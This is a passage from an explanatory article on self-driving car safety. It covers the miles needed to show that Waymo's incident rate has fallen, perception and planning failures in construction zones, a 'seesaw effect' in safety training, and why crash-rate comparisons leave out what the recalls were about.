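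Proving that the incident rate has fallen takes a lot of driving. If Waymo's fleet drove 2 million miles a week, the 13 incidents in the six weeks from early April amount to about one per million miles. At that rate, a developer that drove only about 158,000 miles, as Nuro did in California in 2025, would most likely have had no incidents. Even Waymo would need about 3 million miles of similar driving without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all.

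The recalls don't show that training against a proxy caused these faults. According to DoNews' column *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), some cars in the construction zones may have failed to recognise the closure, a perception problem, while others may have wrongly prioritised avoiding a different hazard, a planning problem. The column argues against blaming the simulated worlds used in training. Construction zones and floods are familiar hazards that training surely covered, but real roads combine them with speeds, traffic and temporary signs in new ways.

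The same column also describes research by Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University and colleagues at the University of Michigan on a "seesaw effect", in which safety training can improve a system in some situations and make it less safe in others. So after a car learns to avoid closed ramps, a developer has to check that it still takes open ones with a few cones beside them.

### The crash record beside the recalls

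Waymo publishes much more favourable crash rates, with about a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. By August 2026 its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a person at the wheel.

There is little independent comment on these figures. Jones wrote only that Waymo had tried to prove statistically that its cars were safer than human drivers, and that it was trying another way to build trust after a few deadly incidents involving pets. Knox and colleagues criticised distance per collision in general because it ignores how difficult the driving was and how serious the collisions were. Waymo accounts for severity by counting serious injuries separately. Accounting for difficulty requires comparing its cars with people driving on similar roads at similar times, and the result depends on how closely those conditions match.

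The reported difference is large enough to leave some room for error. If a poorly matched comparison had made human drivers look twice as dangerous as they are on Waymo's roads, a ten-fold advantage would shrink to five-fold. But the crash rate is also a proxy, and it leaves out most of what the recalls were about. A car that passes a stopped school bus or drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes to the record.
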